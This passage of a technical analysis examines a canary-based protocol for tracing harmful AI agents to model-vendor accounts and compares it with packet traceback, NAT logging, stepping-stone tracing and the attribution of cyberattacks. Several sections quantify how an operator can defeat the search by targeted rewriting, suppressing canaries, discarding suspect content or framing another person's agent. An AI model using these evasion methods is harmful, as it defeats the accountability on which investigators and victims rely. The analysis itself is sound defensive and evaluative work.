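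These rules concern disclosure to governments. A vendor that searched its own log after a complaint and suspended an account would disclose nothing, so it might owe the customer no notice, although the suspension would alert the operator. Police who want a name can seek an order that forbids notice. A warning doesn't remove an entry from the vendor's log, but it gives the operator time to destroy other evidence, open a new account or switch to a private model, and the authority may then get no chance to place a second set of canaries.

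Vendors now handle few such requests. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 620 requests for account details, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies in the first half of 2026, or four to five a day in total. Anthropic counted 22 requests for account details or content in the second half of 2025 and provided data in nine cases. If agents cause as many incidents as Chocron and colleagues expect, and a lawyer has to read every request, legal review will limit how many requests vendors can handle long before the search software does.

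### The authority

The vendor is supposed to authenticate the authority, accept only requests with a legitimate basis, limit their number and record them for audit. Without these safeguards, anyone could use the protocol to identify the person behind an agent.

A recent fraud shows that authentication can work as designed and still let in an impostor. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reported that Revolut, a British online bank, answered emergency data requests from criminals who seem to have been looking for wealthy customers in the crypto business. According to ITPro's *Revolut hands over customer data after fake government request*, the criminals used an account created inside a real government domain, so their messages passed the technical checks. Revolut may have shared data including identity documents and full transaction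 histories.

An impostor could do more harm with the attribution protocol than with a conventional data request, where the requester has to specify whose records they want. With the protocol, the impostor would only need to get a marked message in front of an anonymous person's agent, and the vendor would find the account. A government could unmask a critic this way if the critic's assistant reads incoming mail. Limiting the number of requests would not stop an impostor with a single target, and an audit would find the abuse only afterwards.

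The vendor can reduce the damage by acting on a match itself and withholding the customer's name until it receives valid legal process. It can also confirm each sensitive request through a separate trusted channel, as the security adviser Jake Moore recommended to ITPro. It can ask for evidence of the harm too, because an impostor would then have to fabricate an incident as well as an identity.

### Evading the search without breaking the agent

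Write T for whatever the operator's program does to incoming content x, and U(T) for how well the agent then performs its task. In the notation used earlier, Chocron and colleagues give the operator this problem:

maximise Pr(|P(T(x)) ∩ K| < m), subject to U(T) ≥ U_min.

The operator wants to maximize the chance of no match while keeping performance above a minimum, U_min. Without this minimum, the operator could always avoid a match by using a program that passes nothing to the model.

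Four conditions on the set N are meant to make the problem hard. The set must be large, so that the operator cannot guess the draw. There are 1,184,040 ways to draw seven canaries from 28, but only 36 ways to draw seven from nine. The canaries must be about equally common in ordinary content, or the operator could suppress the rare ones and lose almost nothing. They must look ordinary, so that marked content does not stand out. They must also be useful for the task, so that removing them makes the agent perform worse.

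Common properties are also weaker evidence, so these conditions work against the vendor's need for few false matches.

### Suppressing part of the set

The simplest attack is to choose r of the n canaries in advance and suppress them wherever they appear. The operator does not know which k the authority drew, so the number suppressed by luck follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a set without putting anything back. The search fails if the operator removes more than k − m of the planted canaries:

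Pr(no match) = Σ C(r, j) · C(n − r, k − j) / C(n, k), summed from j = k − m + 1 to the smaller of k and r.

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If seven of 28 properties are drawn and half of the 28 are suppressed, the match fails 81% of the time when at least five of the seven must survive, and 4% of the time when at least two must.

A threshold of two therefore looks attractive until one counts the innocent sessions that reach it. In the hacking tests, an unmarked session set off about six of the 28 detectors. The same distribution gives the chance that enough of those six belong to a random draw of seven:

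| Canaries needed out of seven | Search fails when half the set is suppressed | An unmarked session with six detections matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 48% |
| 3 | 19% | 14% |
| 4 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 81% | 0.1% |

At a threshold of two, a window of 100,000 such sessions would produce about 48,000 false matches. The measured false-match rate at a threshold of five was 3.8%, not 0.1%, because some sessions set off many more detectors than others. A threshold low enough to catch a determined operator would still produce so many false matches that the right session would be hard to find.

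The formula also assumes that suppression is all or nothing and that the detector finds every surviving canary. A rewritten page may retain a faint trace of a property, which the detector catches only some of the time. Measuring how often it does requires an experiment.

### What rewriting achieved

Chocron and colleagues tested two kinds of rewriting by a language model. Generic rewriting changed the wording without knowledge of the canary set. Targeted rewriting used the full list of canaries, though not the draw. With five canaries planted, the search found these shares of marked sessions:

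| Setting | No rewriting | Generic rewriting | Targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Contrary to the revised abstract, the protocol does not withstand adaptive transformations of conversations at five canaries. The experiment covered 180,000 marked conversations, so sampling error does not explain the poor result. The likely reason is that writing habits do not meet the condition that a canary be useful to the agent. A scam agent needs to know that its target has a bank account in Leeds, but not that the target mentioned it in brackets.

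Planting more canaries helps if the vendor requires only a few of them to match. With nine canaries, the search still found 92% of conversations after targeted rewriting when two had to match, and 47% when four had to match.

Rewriting seems to have little effect on detection in web pages, but the vendor has to accept false matches in return. At the five-canary setting, a match on a web page supplied only about 3 bits of evidence, with or without rewriting. If rewriting leaves the false-positive rate for conversations unchanged, a match in a conversation would still supply 3.7 bits after targeted rewriting, slightly more than a match on a web page. However, the search would seldom find a rewritten conversation.

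After targeted rewriting, 20 of the 28 hacking sessions were still recoverable, which is consistent with a true rate of about 53% to 85%. Chocron and colleagues measured false matches only on sessions that had not been rewritten, though they point out that rewriting lengthens pages and might introduce properties that nobody planted.

Some properties were much harder to remove than others. Detectors for charity campaigning, small local businesses and niche hobbies still fired in every hacking session where the authority had planted those properties, though each had only 10 to 18 trials. A page's resemblance to a university or government site was easier to remove by rewriting, because it comes largely from an institutional tone. Chocron and colleagues infer that the surviving properties describe what a page is for. An authority could favour such properties, but it would then have fewer to choose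 from.

Exact codes follow the same pattern. An identifier inside a link tends to survive because changing it breaks the link, whereas a hidden field that looks like a tracking token is among the first things a rewriter removes. In the first version's hacking tests, a rewriter looking for planted codes cut the number of challenges the agent solved from 23 of 45 to 4, but 77% of the codes in filenames still reached the agent. This result is the strongest support for the protocol's central idea in either version, because the operator lost most of the agent's usefulness and usually remained traceable.

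The evidence that rewriting hurts the agent's performance is weaker for the semantic canaries designed for hostile operators. With five planted, the agent solved hacking challenges in six of 28 sessions (21.4%) without rewriting, five of 28 (17.9%) with generic rewriting and seven of 28 (25.0%) with targeted rewriting, so rewriting had no visible effect on performance. Planting the canaries may have lowered performance more, since the agent solved 46% of challenges on unmarked sites. The task losses for web pages and conversations come from other settings, so they should not be paired with the five-canary recovery rates.

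The operator's problem, as written, is to find the best possible T, but each experiment tests a particular rewriter. A more skilful rewriter might remove more canaries and do less damage, so the recovery rates are optimistic estimates of how well the search would work against the best attack.

### Throwing suspect sessions away

An operator can also refuse content that looks marked, so the model never receives it and the agent never acts on it. The operator then also loses ordinary content that happens to show the same properties. Chocron and colleagues' measurements indicate that the operator would discard 84.0% of unmarked conversations, 45.9% of unmarked web pages and 62.7% of unmarked hacking sessions. The conversation figure is for draws of nine canaries and the other two are for draws of seven, so these percentages do not apply to the five-canary settings either.

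How much the loss matters depends on the operator's business. A scraper that skips nearly half of a catalogue has failed at its job, but a scammer who abandons 84% of conversations can make up for it by starting about six times as many, if new targets are easy to find.

The cost also depends on how sensitive the detectors are. Chocron and colleagues varied this in the hacking tests, with seven canaries planted and five needed for a match. In the last column of these selected results, the operator discards any session in which at least five of the 28 detectors fire:

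| Detectors firing on an average unmarked session | Marked sessions found | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Unmarked sessions the operator discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 71.9% | 28.1% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 2.0 | 90.6% | 37.5% | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| 3.3 | 100% | 56.2% | 1.9% | 24.0% |
| 6.3 | 100% | 84.4% | 3.8% | 62.7% |

Chocron and colleagues chose the most sensitive of these settings for the vendor, which makes the search robust and appears to force an operator who discards marked sessions to lose many unmarked ones too. But an operator with similar detectors could use a different setting. At the setting in the second row, the operator would lose 4.7% of unmarked sessions and catch at least 90.6% of marked ones, because any session with five detected canaries has at least five detectors firing. The measured discard rates are therefore not the minimum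 needed for evasion.

Marked hacking sessions look unusual. They set off an average of 24.7 of the 28 detectors, although the authority planted at most seven properties. The practice websites contain little text, so a rewritten page probably stands out more there than it would on a busy commercial site. An authority could check for this before using a page by comparing it with unmarked pages of the same kind.

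### From a guarantee to a measurement

The first version of the paper made a stronger claim, which it called an asymmetry. It claimed that the authority could make evasion as unlikely as it liked by choosing n, k and m, while an operator who suppressed more canaries would lose performance "at a comparable rate". It supported this with a "formal security analysis" that used the hypergeometric distribution.

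The mathematics supports only the claim about chance, because the formula has no term for performance. The claim of a comparable loss rested on an assumption about what agents need. The analysis also assumed that operators could not tell canaries from legitimate content.

Its two numerical examples were also wrong. The first, with 50 canaries, 25 drawn, 18 required and eight suppressed, gave the chance of evasion as 0.38%. The exact figure is 0.20%. The two differ because the paper approximated the distribution with a bell curve. The second example, with 20 suppressed and five required, gave 0.25%. Evasion is impossible in that case, because the operator would have to remove 21 planted canaries but suppresses only 20.

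In the revised paper, Chocron and colleagues state the conditions that the canary set should meet and measure the burden of evasion in each setting. They make no distribution-free claim, which would have to hold whatever an agent's ordinary input looks like. This is a real improvement because a condition can fail a test, unlike a guarantee built on assumptions. The tougher experiments also changed the results for conversations. In the first version, the search still found more than 97% of chats after rewriting, but it used 20 canaries, and the rewriter had no information about them.

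### Framing somebody else

An operator who receives a marked page can pass the whole page to another person's agent, for example by email or in a forum post. The copy includes the canaries, so the operator does not need to know which ones the authority drew. Keeping the draw secret protects against selective removal, but not against this kind of copying. If the copy arrives within the search window, the other person's session will match as strongly as the operator's own.

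Watermarking involves a similar conflict. In a piggyback attack, someone changes a few words of watermarked text to make it false or abusive, and the watermark remains detectable. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) concludes that robust watermarks are inherently vulnerable to this and should not serve alone as proof that content is authentic. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes work that eases the conflict by training a detector to react to changes of meaning and ignore harmless rewording. Such a detector would not help against framing with canaries, because the framer does not need to alter anything.

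People inside the process could also frame someone. *Bileve* (2024) points out that when a watermark uses one secret key for both writing and checking, anyone who can check for the mark can also forge it. Canaries have the same weakness, because an employee of the authority or vendor who knows K can put the same properties in front of an innocent person's agent. The vendor's audit trail would record the search but not the placement, which happens elsewhere. Authorities should therefore keep their own records of what they planted, where and when.

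Digital signatures, which *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* suggests for watermarked text, could prove that the authority wrote the marked page, but they could not distinguish the page from a copy, which would carry the same signature.

A vendor can test a suspicious match by checking the session against draws that nobody planted. A session full of recognisable properties will match almost any draw, so its match is very weak evidence. But genuine targets in the hacking tests would often fail this check too. A session that sets off 25 of 28 detectors matches at least five of seven in about 99% of random draws, so two simultaneous investigations could easily return each other's agents.

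Reviewers can also check how the content entered the session. A pasted copy will usually appear inside an email or a post, whereas an agent that fetched the page itself will usually have requested its address in an earlier output. A framer could get around this check by sending the innocent agent a link that leads it to fetch the page. Giving each visitor a separate code, as described earlier, would defeat this tactic, but the semantic canaries that the protocol needs against hostile operators are hard to vary for each visitor.

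## Comparison with tracing packets, subscribers and relayed traffic

Long before AI agents existed, investigators had to match a victim's records against records held by someone else. Since the 1990s, network engineers have worked on three versions of this task: tracing a packet to its source, identifying which customer was using a shared internet address, and following an intruder back through a chain of relays. Parts of agent attribution are the same problems, and some of the existing solutions still apply.

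### Tracing packets

The internet carries data in packets, each with a source address in its header. The sender fills in that address and can make it up. A false address keeps replies from reaching the sender, but someone flooding a server with traffic does not want replies. The victim then receives packets that carry the wrong source address. The routers that forwarded them could identify the neighbour each packet came from, but ordinarily kept no record of it.

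Savage, Wetherall and colleagues proposed in *Practical Network Support for IP Traceback* (2000) that routers record the path of traffic in the packets themselves. Each router marks a small random share of the packets it forwards, and the victim of an attack reconstructs the path from the marks. The victim can do this without help from internet providers, even after the attack has ended.

The drawback is that one packet carries very little. Suppose every router overwrites the mark in one packet out of 25, and 20 routers lie between the attacker and the victim. The farthest router's mark arrives only if the other 19 leave it alone, which happens for

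(1/25) × (24/25)¹⁹ ≈ 1.8%

of packets, or about one in 54. A flood soon supplies enough marks, but a single malformed packet that crashes a machine does not.

Likewise, a watermark that carries a customer number leaves the evidence with the victim, but a short message contains too little of it to identify the customer.

Snoeren, Partridge and colleagues, in *Hash-Based IP Traceback* (2001), wanted to trace single packets, so they moved the record back into the routers. Storing the packets themselves was out of the question. A router with 16 of the fastest links of the time would have needed 1.2 terabytes for one minute of traffic. Their routers store a digest of each packet instead:

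1. The router takes 28 bytes of the packet: the header, with the fields that change along the way blanked out, and the first eight bytes of content.
2. It runs these bytes through several hash functions. Each function turns them into a position in a long row of bits, all of which start at 0.
3. It sets the bits at those positions to 1, and does the same for every other packet it forwards.
4. To check for a packet later, it computes the positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the router did not forward the packet. If all of them are 1, it probably did.

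The 28 bytes are enough to tell almost all packets apart. In a sample of about 985,000 packets from a university's internet connection, only 0.00092% shared them with a different packet. Most errors come from the row of bits, which engineers call a Bloom filter. It produces a false match when other packets happen to have set every bit that the search checks. With k hash functions, n packets and m bits, the chance is about

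(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

With three functions and five bits per packet, 45% of the bits in a full table are 1, and the chance that three chosen bits are all 1 is 9.2%. With eight functions and 12 bits per packet, the chance that all eight chosen bits are 1 falls to 0.3%.

Packet tracing can work with an error rate of 9.2% because it follows a path from router to router. The same rate would make a single search of a large log useless. The trace starts at the victim's router, checks the tables of the neighbouring routers for the packet, and continues only from those whose tables match it. Each router picks its hash functions at random and replaces them with every new table, so a packet that matches one table by accident is no more likely to match the next, and false branches soon end. Snoeren and colleagues calculated that a trace along a path of 32 routers would wrongly include fewer than five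 others on average. In simulations on the network of a large American provider, with about 70 routers, the number stayed well below that limit, even with tables whose false-match rate could reach 12.5%.

A vendor has no neighbouring logs to check a match against. It can place canaries repeatedly, but this is a weaker check because customers' writing habits, which the vendor can't change, tend to make the errors coincide. Routers get independent errors by changing their hash functions.

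The two kinds of search also call for different trade-offs between errors. Snoeren and colleagues require that a trace never exonerate the attacker, and theirs always includes the true path as long as the routers work correctly. They accept some false matches, which only give investigators another router to examine. A false match in a vendor's log points to the wrong customer, so a vendor may reasonably prefer to miss some agents.

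### Keeping a record briefly

A router can keep the digests only as long as it has room for them. Snoeren and colleagues assume one minute, which would take 23.4 gigabytes on a large router with 32 fast links. The victim has to notice the attack and request a trace within that time. If inaccurate clocks make it unclear when the packet passed, the router has to search several tables, and the false-match rate rises in proportion. Widening the search window in a vendor's log has the same effect.

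Snoeren and colleagues' handling of the deadline would suit a vendor well. When a trace request arrives, their system checks that it is authentic and immediately copies the relevant tables to longer-term storage, so the search can take as long as it needs. A vendor could likewise preserve a few minutes of its log as soon as an authenticated request arrived. A lawyer could then decide whether to search it, without having to do so before the log was due to be deleted.

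A vendor could also keep digests instead of text, for example by entering every run of eight consecutive tokens from a session into a Bloom filter for that session. At 12 bits per run, a session of 10,000 tokens would take about 15 kilobytes, and a million sessions would take 15 gigabytes. Text that the agent's program resends with each call would take no extra space, because it would set the same bits again. A victim's reply of 20 tokens contains 13 such runs. An unrelated session would have to match all 13 by accident, with a chance of about 0.3% for each, so practically all false matches would come from sessions in which someone had used the same words.

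The digests would mainly protect customers. Somebody who broke into the store could test whether a session contained a particular sentence but could not read the session. The digests would save little space, because the tokens themselves are about as compact. The method would find only exact text in inputs or outputs, so it would miss semantic canaries. A zero-retention contract might forbid even digests.

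Packet tracing is also harder when packets change along the way. Some routers wrap a packet inside another or replace its addresses, and they then have to store enough information to undo the change. If a machine under the attacker's control alters the packet, the trace stops there. Snoeren and colleagues count this as a success, because that machine either needs fixing or is part of the attack. The computer running an agent's program is such a machine. But a trace from the victim reaches only the machine that sent the packets, and a careful operator sends them through a relay.

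Investigators seldom need packet tracing for agents. An agent that reads web pages or answers messages has to receive replies, so it must use a real address, which the victim's server log already contains. Identifying who was using that address is harder.

### Finding one customer behind a shared address

An internet address once identified a single customer of an internet provider. The central pool of addresses in the older but still widely used IPv4 format ran out in February 2011, and many providers now make customers share addresses. Their equipment replaces each customer's private address with a public one and assigns each connection a source port, a number up to 65,535 that the equipment uses to deliver replies to the right customer. According to Europol's *Carrier-Grade Network Address Translation (CGN) and the Going Dark Problem* (2017), thousands or even hundreds of thousands of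 customers can share one address at once.

Suppose a website receives a threat at 20:15:07 from port 40112 of a shared address. The provider's log for that address includes these connections:

| Customer | Port | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elder | 40112 | 20:15:04 | 20:15:09 |
| Fir | 40112 | 20:15:31 | 20:15:58 |
| Hazel | 51877 | 20:14:50 | 20:16:20 |
| Larch | 23009 | 20:15:02 | 20:15:40 |

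If the website logged the port and the exact second, only Elder matches. If it logged the port but only the minute, Fir matches too, because the equipment reused the port 22 seconds later. If it logged the second but no port, the suspects are Elder, Hazel and Larch. With only the minute and the address, all four are suspects. On an address with 1,000 active customers, a missing port would leave 1,000 suspects, and the investigator would lose about 10 bits of evidence.

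Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues (2011) described the remedy in *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers*, published the year the addresses ran out. They advise anyone who runs a server to log the source port and a time accurate to the second, because some equipment reuses ports almost immediately. They write that a provider cannot unambiguously identify a customer without both.

Police have often lacked the records needed to single out one customer behind a shared internet address. In one child-abuse case described by Europol, investigators had to look into all 50 customers who were using an address because the cloud service that held the material had not logged the details that would have identified the uploader. In a 2016 survey of European cybercrime investigators, 80% said they regularly met this problem. One country reported that more than half of its criminal investigations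 involved mobile internet addresses, and that it could not attribute 90% of those because customers shared them. Mounier, of Europol's cybercrime centre, told network engineers that most access providers could not name a subscriber when given a legal order and an address.

O'Reilly (2018), in *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, examined why so few servers log the port. Logging it would usually add about six bytes to each entry. But administrators did not know they would need it, some software could not record it, and only one of the server products reviewed recorded it by default. Changing the log format could also break the tools that read the logs.

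If the victim failed to record the port, providers could try to make up for it by logging every site that every customer visits. O'Reilly puts connection logs at 150 megabytes per customer per month, or 150 terabytes for a million customers. The estimate comes from *Deterministic Address Mapping to Reduce Logging in Carrier-Grade NAT Deployments* (Donley, Grundemann and colleagues, 2014), which proposes giving each customer a range of ports so that the provider has far fewer assignments to record. Even a log of every site visited might not identify the customer, since many people behind one address may be using the same popular website at the same moment.

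Shared addresses now carry a large part of the internet's traffic. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied requests to one of the largest content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. They looked for addresses with the smooth daily rhythm that appears when the erratic traffic of many households is combined. The 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses that showed this pattern sent 41.1% of the IPv4 requests. The researchers estimate that each such address generally serves at least 50 to 100 subscribers. Such sharing accounted for about 5.6% of requests under IPv6, the newer format with plenty of addresses.

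*Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) reports that the EU has had no common rules on what providers must keep since its highest court struck down the old ones in 2014. Europol and its judicial counterpart, Eurojust, want providers to keep port numbers as well as addresses, while the campaign group EDRi warns that this could seriously interfere with privacy.

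### What an agent has in place of a port

A source port is a better mark than any canary because the sender cannremove it without losing the replies and breaking the connection. Chocron and colleagues want their semantic canaries to be useful to the agent so that it has a similar reason to keep them, but an agent can usually manage without particular wording or the tone of a page.

In a vendor's log, the closest equivalent to a port would be the number of an individual model call. If agents attached that number to every message and page request, a vendor could find the session as easily as the provider in the example found Elder. An operator could do this today, but a hostile one would leave the number out because the agent doesn't need it to work.

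The comparison fits resellers much better. A reseller that sends many customers' calls to a vendor under one account hides those customers, as address translation hides subscribers. If both companies logged a shared number for each call, it would identify the customer, as a port number identifies the subscriber. Vendors could require resellers to keep this number, which would take a few bytes per call.

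Subscriber lookup also shows that authorities can make many requests when each one names an exact identifier, such as an account, a phone number or an address. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2025) counted 303,289 requests for user data from EU authorities to eight online companies in 2024, of which 76% succeeded. A request based on a list of writing habits would need far more explanation and review.

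AI companies are still a minor source of evidence. When Europol asked officers to name up to five kinds of online service that mattered most in their investigations, 8% named AI platforms, compared with none the year before. Connection logs remained among the data they valued most.

In the European debate, Mildebrath and González Vidal mention "login traps" as an alternative to storing everyone's data. Police ask a platform to tell them as soon as a suspect next logs in, then take the new IP address to the internet provider before its records expire. Like a canary, a login trap creates a new record when the old one is gone, and both fail if the suspect never comes back.

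### Following an intruder through relays

Even a perfect subscriber lookup may lead to the wrong person. An intruder can log in to one hijacked machine, use it to log in to another, and attack from there. The victim sees the address of the last machine, whose owner is also a victim. Network engineers call these intermediate machines stepping stones. Whoever monitors a network that contains one has the useful record, because they can compare incoming connections with outgoing ones.

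In *Holding Intruders Accountable on the Internet* (1995), Staniford-Chen and Heberlein compared the content of connections, because commands typed at one end of a chain of connections pass along it unchanged. Their system reduced each minute of a connection to a 24-byte summary of its characters, called a thumbprint, and looked for connections with matching thumbprints. This method fails when the connections are encrypted, because the same command looks different on each one.

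Encrypted traffic still reveals the timing of keystrokes. In *Detecting Stepping Stones* (2000), Zhang and Paxson used pauses in that timing to link connections. If an intruder stops for half a second and then resumes, the pause ends at nearly the same moment on every link in the chain. Two connections whose pauses repeatedly end together probably belong to the same chain. The method worked well on traffic from large sites, but it also found many people who went through an intermediate machine for legitimate reasons. A correct match therefore did not prove an attack, just as a canary in a log does not prove that its reader did any harm.

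An intruder can blur the rhythm by delaying packets at random. Donoho, Flesia and colleagues (2002) asked how far this could go in *Multiscale Stepping-Stone Detection*. They assumed a limit on delay, since nobody typing commands will wait minutes for each response. Counting packets shows why the limit matters. Write N(t) for the number of packets a connection has carried by time t. If the relay adds and drops nothing, and delays no packet by more than Δ, then

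N_in(t − Δ) ≤ N_out(t) ≤ N_in(t).

At one packet a second and a maximum delay of five seconds, the two counts can differ only by the packets from the last five seconds, usually about five. The counts for two unrelated connections whose packets arrive at random at the same rate would typically differ by about 85 after an hour. Donoho and colleagues used wavelets, a mathematical tool that separates short-term from long-term patterns, and concluded that delay cannot disguise a sufficiently long connection. They also considered dummy packets that the intruder adds at one relay and removes at another. These can hide more, but an intruder who wants every link to look equally busy must send a lot of extra traffic.

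### Marking the traffic

All these methods passively compare existing traffic. *Robust Correlation of Encrypted Attack Traffic Through Stepping Stones by Manipulation of Interpacket Delays* (Wang and Reeves, 2003) instead adds a mark to the traffic by changing the gaps between packets. For example, a gap of 230 milliseconds, measured in steps of 100 milliseconds, rounds to 2, and even numbers stand for 0. To write a 1, the marker delays the second packet by 70 milliseconds, which makes the gap 300 milliseconds, or 3 steps. Random changes of less than 50 milliseconds will not affect the reading, and spreading each bit over many gaps lets the mark survive larger disturbances. Wang and Reeves showed that both kinds of error can be made arbitrarily small if the connection is long enough and the intruder's delays are limited and random.

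Later designs made the marks harder to notice. RAINBOW, which Houmansadr, Kiyavash and Borisov presented in 2009, records the original timing so that the detector can subtract it. The added delays can therefore be hundreds of times smaller than in earlier schemes. An opponent who sees several connections with the same mark can still line them up and look for what they share. For the same reason, an authority has cause to draw new random canaries for each case.

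An earlier paper by Wang, Reeves, Wu and Yuill, *Sleepy Watermark Tracing* (2001), comes closer to agent attribution. When the victim's system detects an intrusion, it adds a distinctive string to its replies. The string travels back through the chain towards the intruder, and routers along the way check for it. It uses characters that erase themselves on a terminal, so that the intruder would not see it. Chocron and colleagues call text watermarking the closest existing work to theirs, but this system shares the feature they consider essential, a signal that starts on the victim's side and travels into the attacker's.

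Investigators can trace an agent passively, through output matching, or actively, with a canary. Output matching works on old incidents, while a canary works only if the agent is still running. Investigators of relayed traffic face much the same choice. They can correlate traffic passively, which requires a long connection, or mark it, which requires someone to change the traffic while it flows.

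### Why an agent is a harder relay

A stepping stone copies what it receives, but an agent can read a page about a company's staff and write an email to one of them, so comparing characters, by thumbprint or any other method, would not connect the two. The timing of an agent's actions is also less closely tied to its inputs. One page may lead to no action or to fifty, and a script the model wrote in a single call may keep producing actions for hours.

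The limit on delay that makes packet counts hard to disguise almost disappears with agents. An intruder at a keyboard needs a response within seconds, but there may be nobody waiting for an agent. Suppose an agent averages one action a minute but can hold each one back for up to four hours. Its incoming and outgoing counts could then differ by 240. Two unrelated streams at that rate would take about 20 days to drift that far apart, because the time needed grows with the square of the delay. Even this estimate assumes that the agent takes one action for each item it reads, which is rarely true.

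The vendor's log links each input with its output. The only relay left between the log and the outside world is the operator's program. If that program passes text along with few changes, the 1995 method of comparing content works again.

The operator's program can still alter text when the operator isn't trying to hide anything. Chocron and colleagues give the examples of a telephone agent whose speech recognition mishears a reference code, and an agent that replaces old messages with short summaries to save space. A hostile operator's rewriting can change wording and timing at once, and nobody has shown a limit on it comparable to the one Donoho and colleagues found for delay. Chocron and colleagues measured lost performance to try to find such a limit by experiment.

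### Recognising agents from encrypted traffic

Researchers have also begun to identify agents by watching their encrypted connections. Encryption hides the text but not the size, direction or timing of the packets. When a chatbot sends an answer piece by piece, the size of each packet also reveals the length of a word or part of one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their computers, reviews this research. One attack of this kind reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

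*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) applies the idea to agents. An agent that searches the web, runs code and then writes an answer produces a different pattern of traffic from one that only searches. The researchers gave various agents prompts designed to bring out their typical behaviour, recorded the traffic and trained a neural network to recognise each agent. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, the system reached an F1 score of 0.866 out of a maximum of 1. The score combines the share of identifications that are right with the share of cases found.

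*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) tries to recognise the model from recorded traffic. It computes 176 statistics from each recording, such as packet lengths, bursts and idle periods, and compares ten open-weight models answering the same prompts. In a separate test, it holds the model fixed and tries to recognise the category of prompt. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a large benchmark in which model recognition reached 97.7% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each model equal weight.

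None of this identifies a customer, because "agent" in these studies means a kind of agent, and thousands of people may be running copies of it. A fingerprint is therefore limited in the same way as a watermark that identifies only the model. *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that such analysis gives a probabilistic answer and does not lead to a particular user. The analysis also requires recording traffic between the agent and its model, which a victim cannot access, and it reveals the topics of innocent people's conversations. At a large internet provider, the agent in question would be rare, so the analysis would also produce many false matches.

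The company that hosts the operator's machine carries both the agent's actions and the encrypted calls to the model. The destination of those calls normally identifies the vendor, so the authority would know whom to ask. If the hosting company also supplied the source address, source port and exact time of one call, the vendor could look up the account directly, provided it had logged the same details. This simpler method is subscriber lookup in reverse and needs no canary or classifier.

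But the hosting company must be the one whose systems run the agent. In the Hugging Face case, the trail led to a hijacked application on Modal, while the agents were running on OpenAI's systems. Modal would probably have seen relayed commands in its traffic but no calls to a model. Investigators would first have had to trace the relay back to its source. The older timing methods could still help with that, because an ordinary relay stood between the agent and its victim.

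| | Packet tracing | Subscriber lookup | Relayed connections | Agent attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | One packet, or a flood of them | Address, port and time of a connection | A connection arriving from a relay | Messages, requests or commands from an agent |
| Who holds the other record | Routers; with marking, the victim | Internet provider | Whoever monitors a network along the chain | Model vendor, and sometimes a reseller |
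| Search key | Digest of 28 bytes, or marks in the header | Address, port and time | Content, timing or an added mark | Exact text, a planted string or a set of properties |
| Time window | About a minute for digests | A second to find the customer; records may last months | The length of the connection | Seconds to hours, within the vendor's retention period |
| Adversary | Forges addresses and may control some routers | Cannot remove the port, but can use a relay | Encrypts, delays and adds dummy packets | Rewrites or discards content, and may copy marks to other agents |
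| Main limits | Covers only participating networks | Fails if the server did not log the port | Needs monitoring along the chain; many relays are legitimate | Needs a hosted model and surviving text; innocent sessions can match |
| What a match identifies | A path back to a machine or network | A subscriber | The previous link in the chain | An account |

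## Comparison with attributing cyberattacks to groups and states

When a government or a security company attributes a cyberattack, it usually names a hacking group or a state, which is more ambitious than finding an account. *Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2011) argues that the attribution problem is several different problems. Investigators may want to find a machine's owner, its physical location or the person responsible for what it did, and the right target depends on what they plan to do.

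One of their examples is a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. To stop the flood, the victim needs only enough of the machines' addresses to block most of it. Blocking the wrong computer does little harm, because its user only loses access to one website for a few minutes. Prosecutors need to identify the person who controls the hijacked machines, but they can wait until the attack is over.

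### Machine, person and responsible party

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin distinguishes between attributing an attack to a machine, to the human intruder who sets it in motion, and to the party ultimately responsible. Lin imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from 84-year-old Karen's computer in Arkansas, which George has hijacked from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service. The friend complained about something happening at the San Francisco site, but neither mentioned hacking.

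Computer forensics might trace the attack from San Francisco to Karen's machine and then to Greece. Identifying George would take other evidence, such as a question George had posted in a private hackers' forum. Lin thinks that deciding whether to hold George, the crime group, Russia, China or Greece responsible depends partly on political and legal judgement, so no log could settle it.

An account at a model vendor falls between Lin's machine and human intruder:

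| Target | Evidence that usually identifies it | What the account link contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Addresses, server logs, malware left behind | The address that called the model, if the vendor logged it |
| Account | Text or marks in the vendor's log | The answer itself |
| Person | Logins, typing rhythm, intercepted messages | A name and payment details to check, which may be false or stolen |
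| Organisation or state | Targets, motives, money, intelligence | Standing instructions and other sessions, which may suggest a purpose |

When an agent carries out an intrusion, there may be no person who pressed the keys. Lin's definition allows for this because it includes anyone who otherwise sets an intrusion in motion, but Lin assumes that person meant harm. Lin treats attribution as a question that normally arises once investigators suspect foul play, whereas agent attribution also has to cover accidents. For example, OpenAI's staff started the test runs that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, but that doesn't mean any of them chose Hugging Face as a target.

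### Many weak clues or one record

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a judgement with degrees of confidence, not a case that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Analysts reach this judgement by combining technical analysis of how the intrusion happened, operational analysis of the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile, and strategic analysis of who was responsible and why. Confidence tends to fall as the questions become more political, because traces on a computer can show how an intruder got in but seldom show the motive.

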